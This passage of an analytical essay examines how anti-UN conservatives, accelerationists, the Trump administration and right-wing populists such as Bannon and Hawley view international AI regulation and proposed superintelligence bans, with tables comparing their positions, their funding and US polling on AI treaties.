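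Trump's officials mostly came from Silicon Valley. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists the connections. David Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, which Thiel co-founded, and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's firm. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Jacob Helberg advises the head of Palantir, and J.D. Vance worked at one of Thiel's investment firms. None of these careers included work in the anti-UN movement. Trump himself has a thin connection to that movement, having given Alex Jones a friendly interview in December 2015. At the Republican convention the next summer he promised "Americanism, not globalism", so he was using the term this way years before he applied "globalist" to AI.

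Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, has stronger ties to the older movement against world government than most people who accuse AI safety of globalism. In 2012 he published a novel called *Agenda 21*, in which the UN plan of that name has turned America into a dictatorship. He also revived interest in the books of W. Cleon Skousen, who had defended the Birch Society in the 1960s. Yet in 2025 Beck signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

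| Critics | People and organisations in common with the anti-UN movement | Money in common | Whom they cite | Set phrases in common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New American, Newman, DeWeese | The same ones | The society's own supporters | UN documents; lately Thiel | "World government", "sovereignty" | Inheritance |
| Adams, tierneyrealnewsnetwork | Alex Jones, for Adams | None known | Adams's own site; Sacks and Musk | "Globalist", "New World Order" | Inherited story, separate organisations |
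| Accelerationists and libertarians | Ron Paul; Charles Koch until 1968 | Koch gifts to some think tanks | Economists, Bostrom | "World government" | Mostly resemblance |
| Thiel | Ron Paul | A gift to Paul's supporters | Solovyov, Benson, Schmitt, the Bible | "One world" | Resemblance |
| Trump administration | Jones's programme, for Trump | None known | American interests | "Globalist" | Mainly a shared word |
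| Beck | Skousen's books, Agenda 21 | None known | Fellow signatories include Bengio and Hinton | Formerly "Agenda 21" | Inheritance, on the other side |

The old movement now borrows more from the newcomers than they borrow from it. Dragu quoted Thiel in The New American, and the pro-Trump newsletter quotes Sacks and Elon Musk. Andreessen's essays don't quote Newman. The Birch Society told the story first, and Silicon Valley added technical arguments and famous names.

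Some supporters of an AI treaty also draw on older ideas. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI takes its name from the 1946 American proposal for an international atomic authority. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, counts ten organisations in the coalition, from the protest group PauseAI to the World Federalist Movement, founded in 1947 to promote a world federation. The charge that some supporters of an AI treaty want a world government is true of the World Federalists. But their coalition is small, and the chip rules that Congress is considering came from people who want to beat China.

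### The statement that Bannon and Beck signed

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories included Beck, Prince Harry, Meghan Markle, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

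Steve Bannon's support for the ban surprised people most. He was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the *War Room* podcast. *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), a Reuters report published by The Star, describes his support as a possible sign of unease about AI among right-wing populists, at a time when people with ties to Silicon Valley hold influential posts in the administration.

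The sentence doesn't name anyone who would enforce the ban. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House that summer, thought the omission was fatal. According to Marketing AI Institute, he argued that the ban could end only once somebody had shown how to build superintelligence safely, so somebody would have to work on it in a government-approved institution. A consortium of governments, which already have armies and police, would then have sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

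This objection is serious. If Ball is right, the populists' ban would lead to roughly the body that anti-globalists fear. But his argument assumes that the ban will end. A permanent ban would need enforcement but no approved laboratory. He also assumes that nobody could establish safety by theory or by experiments on weaker systems, which is likely but not certain.

ControlAI's founder, Miotti, has answered the part about enforcement. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he writes that an international ban "does not mean a global regulator". He wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others, and use their control of the chip supply to check that nobody else builds it. He sees the October statement as evidence of momentum for this. His plan avoids a world authority, but it requires strong countries to stop everyone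 else from building superintelligence, so a sovereigntist in a weak country might see little difference between the two.

### What the populists want instead

Bannon has since moved away from the statement, or at least explained it in a way few of the other signatories would. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter from Humans First, a conservative group. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the letter asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models and government approval before their release. The letter complained of "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. Newman and Prophecy News Watch make much the same complaint about the UN, but the letter's elites are the heads of AI companies.

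In September Bannon shared a stage with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, at an event organised by FLI. Earlier that month Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). At the event he called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the most advanced development. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party by denying it chips, including smuggled ones, and access to American technology. Sanders also favours an act of Congress, while Bannon would rather Trump used executive orders, according to Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*.

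NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) gives the clearest account of Bannon's position. He wants regulation but not a halt to American AI. He argued that once the United States had cut China off, it could take its time and set up a regulator, which might resemble the Atomic Energy Commission. He also wants to expel Chinese citizens who work for American AI companies. He distrusts the companies now asking for rules because rules could protect the largest laboratories from competition.

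The Atomic Energy Commission is a surprising model for someone on the anti-elite right. Congress created it in 1946 and gave it ownership of essentially all the fissile material in the country, and private companies could not own any until 1964. The 1946 law also introduced the "born secret" rule that MIRI's draft treaty cites. An AI regulator with the commission's original powers would own the chips, whereas the international plans would mostly leave them with the companies.

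The quarantine would need surveillance too. Bannon told NPR that America could shut down Chinese AI "because we give them everything", but China makes chips of its own, and smugglers have kept bringing in American ones. To find the smuggled chips, officials would have to track chips in Malaysia and Singapore at least as closely as the Chip Security Act would. The authority would be entirely American, which presumably makes it acceptable to Bannon.

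Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has gone further in legislation than anyone else on the populist right. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The department would also have to give Congress options for dealing with superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. Hawley, a nationalist, has thus adopted a computing-power threshold, the safety researchers' favourite tool, but has no interest in an international agency.

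Senator Josh Hawley doesn't use the language of the anti-UN movement either. In a 2025 speech, which his office published as *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025), he attacked transhumanism, the wish to surpass human limits through technology, for concentrating power in "a small elite". His *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) deals with jobs, data centres and safety, and begins with a council meeting in Festus, Missouri, that drew hundreds of residents. In *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), from Blaze Media, the company Beck founded, Bannon asks "Who controls the country?" and answers that at present "the tech bros" do. Welch asked the same question in 1958 and blamed communists.

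Libertarians have noticed how much power this would give Washington. In *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, from Chicago's Morning Answer, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, grants that Hawley raises real questions. But she compares him to Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and says he likes big-government solutions when he is the one running the government. The conservative site PJ Media accuses both Bannon and Sanders of whipping up hysteria.

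### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

In September 2026 Vance went on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. According to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, he asked why people at the frontier of AI say they have built Frankenstein and then propose "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. He told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," and said that if it was too late to stop, they should build defences. He complained that companies wanting to protect themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models could not get the tools to do it.

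Vance's accusation is more direct than Trump's phrase "a globalist scheme" because Vance said who was asking for the one-world structure. He misdescribed what most of them wanted. OpenAI's 2023 post, which called for an international authority, comes closest to his description, but the summer's "Pacing the Frontier" letter was addressed to Washington.

Vance said that everyone he knew considered Dario Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's warnings were not a scheme to get rules that suited Anthropic. But *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance also called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". His position seems to be that an honest warning can still lead to a bad institution. Thiel makes a similar argument about frightened people, and Vance once worked for him, though no public evidence shows that Vance got the phrase from Thiel.

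Miotti quotes the Frankenstein line as a sign that a ban has support on the right. In context, the line supports a ban only weakly, because Vance was telling companies to stop voluntarily and not to ask the government for regulation. A company that stops alone loses its customers to one that carries on, which is why some companies want rules that bind everybody. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, regards the remark as a half-sceptical pose that other Republicans could copy as they try to move beyond Trump. The administration has not adopted a ban.

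### Where the critics part

| Question | Accelerationists and libertarians | Trump administration | Anti-UN writers | Right-wing populists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN bodies for AI | Against | Against, but talks to Beijing | Against; Newman would leave the UN | Bannon and Hawley want an American regulator |
| Chip controls | Against caps and registers at home | Allows some sales to China, with checks on buyers | Rarely mention them | Bannon would cut China off |
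| Open-weight models | Strongly for | For, in the 2025 Action Plan | Adams and the pro-Trump newsletter strongly for | Hawley criticised Meta over the LLaMA leak |
| Data centres | For | Strongly for | Adams thinks they hoard computing power | Hawley wants to protect households' electricity bills from them |
| Federal regulation | As little as possible | Voluntary testing and promises | Fear it will reach speech and privacy | Mandatory tests and government approval |
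| Ban on superintelligence | Against | Against; Vance tells companies to stop themselves | Adams calls the anti-AI movement a dead end | Bannon signed a call for one, and so did Beck |

The three groups that object most to international control all oppose UN bodies, generally favour open-weight models and show no enthusiasm for a ban on superintelligence. But they disagree about data centres and oppose the UN for different reasons. A libertarian who objects to any powerful regulator opposes Hawley's bill and an agency in Geneva for the same reason, while the administration objects to the agency mainly because it would be foreign.

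A shared dislike of the same institution is enough to block a treaty, which needs 67 votes in the Senate, but not enough to govern with. The administration can't satisfy both Andreessen and Bannon on testing, and it has already sided with most accelerationists by keeping tests voluntary. Adams and Thiel would disagree almost as sharply, because Adams regards transhumanism as part of the threat and Thiel has financed research on extending human life.

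Journalists have also doubted that the other new grouping, from Bannon to Sanders, is a real coalition. Curi wrote that the September event showed the limits of the convergence, because speakers agreed that safeguards were necessary but not on what they should be. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that safety advocates' new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. An FLI spokesman had boasted to the paper that only AI could unite Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. All four had endorsed a declaration with headings, such as "Keeping Humans In Charge", that are general enough for almost anyone to support.

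A Transformer article argues that the important division is over money, not ideas. It says technology companies have used the story of a race with China to win contracts and fend off regulation, and that the story exaggerates Beijing's aims. On this account, most opposition to AI rules is lobbying. That may explain the opposition of some companies and officials, but Newman was warning about the UN and AI before there were any frontier rules for the industry to lobby against.

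### Who pays

Meta and investors in AI have paid for much of the campaign against regulation. Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm launched the fund Leading the Future. Transformer also lists the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta finances, and two political committees that Meta set up. Andreessen's firm also paid for a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models.

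These groups spend their money arguing that treaties and rules would help a foreign rival, and they hardly mention the UN. The California website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Leading the Future says it opposes policies that would help China gain superiority. If industry money had created the world-government charge, one would expect to see it in the advertisements.

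The safety side has rich backers too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for research centres that influenced Biden's chip policy. It also helped fund a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, which could bias the magazine's account of industry lobbying. FLI received early support from Musk and the software investor Jaan Tallinn, according to The Star. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency that it sold for about $665 million, several times what Leading the Future had raised at its launch.

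FLI organised both the October 2025 statement and the September 2026 event where Bannon and Sanders appeared. Much of the left-right alliance over AI has met at FLI's invitation. The Inquirer also reported that safety groups were backing influencers' videos about AI. Sacks would call all this manufactured, but Bannon's quarrel with the technology industry is years older than the statement or the event, so FLI could not have manufactured it.

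### What voters say about international agreements

Polls give very different pictures of American opinion on AI treaties, and the wording explains much of the difference.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | A treaty against autonomous weapons, after arguments on both sides | 75% in favour | 77% in favour |
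| ARI, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Trump negotiating a deal that would hold China to American rules | 77% in favour | Not asked |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, or act independently | About 60% act independently | About 60% coordinate |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2026 | 12 states and 28 congressional districts, all competitive | Treaties to regulate large-scale AI | Two-thirds in favour in nearly every place | Two-thirds in favour in nearly every place |

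The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, briefs people on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against before asking what they think. Its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found almost no party gap on a ban on autonomous weapons, although respondents were told that the United States and other military powers did not support it. Even in very Republican states, 71 per cent backed the ban. An earlier survey by the program, of 3,610 registered voters, found that voters wanted Washington to help establish an international agency for large AI projects, which is close to what Prophecy News Watch fears. The program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) covers states such as Alaska, Texas and Ohio, according to the list in its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), so the findings don't come from Democratic strongholds.

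These surveys show what people think after a fair briefing, but most voters never get one, and a real campaign would not give each side equal time. The methods also have limits. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) recruited its sample from opt-in online panels and reports a response rate of 7.9 per cent, though it weighted the answers to match the population.

The Fox News poll, which a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together, includes the question that bears most directly on sovereignty. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that voters split 51 to 49 in favour of coordinating with other countries, with independents evenly divided. The parties took opposite sides, even though 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans wanted regulation to put the public interest ahead of innovation. So Republican voters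 who want to act independently are not asking for the light regulation that accelerationists prefer.

The survey of Republicans was paid for by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) publishes the full wording. The question says that Trump could "force" China to accept American rules, lists terrorists and nuclear weapons among the dangers, and says that America would set the global standard. Only 9 per cent opposed such a deal, which is unsurprising because the question mentions no drawback for the United States.

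Other polls suggest that China matters more to voters than world government does. In a Politico poll in September, 63 per cent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they nevertheless split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and that Trump's voters were the keenest to stay ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people wanted AI to develop more slowly but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. One country can't easily do both on its own, but an agreement with Beijing might make both possible.

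Neither party has a clear lead with the public on AI yet. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Few people considered either party better at handling it, though 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's record. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

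Data centres divide Trump from the public more sharply than any treaty does. The New Republic cites an August survey by the energy news site Heatmap in which 75 per cent opposed building them in their own communities, and reports that Trump had called the opponents "backwards and poor". People object to data centres for reasons such as power bills, water and noise, which require no view on superintelligence. A town council that refuses planning permission still limits computing power, without a chip register or foreign inspectors.

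Wording changes the answers here as well. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked whether they would ban a local data centre or allow it. The ban was chosen by 57 per cent when the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, and by 38 per cent when the alternative was a centre with mandatory safeguards.

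None of these surveys ran the equivalent test on sovereignty. A pollster would have to describe the same AI treaty to everyone and tell a random half that foreign inspectors would enter American data centres, or that an international body could overrule Congress. The gap between the two halves would show how much the world-government charge reduces support for the treaty. The nearest substitute is a comparison of two polls of Republicans from the same month. In the first, 77 per cent told ARI's pollster that they would back a deal with China on American terms. A week later, most told Fox that the United States should act independently. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison can't measure the effect, but it suggests that many Republicans would accept a treaty if Trump wrote it. Neither pollster asked about Chinese inspections of American data centres, which Beijing would probably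 want in return.
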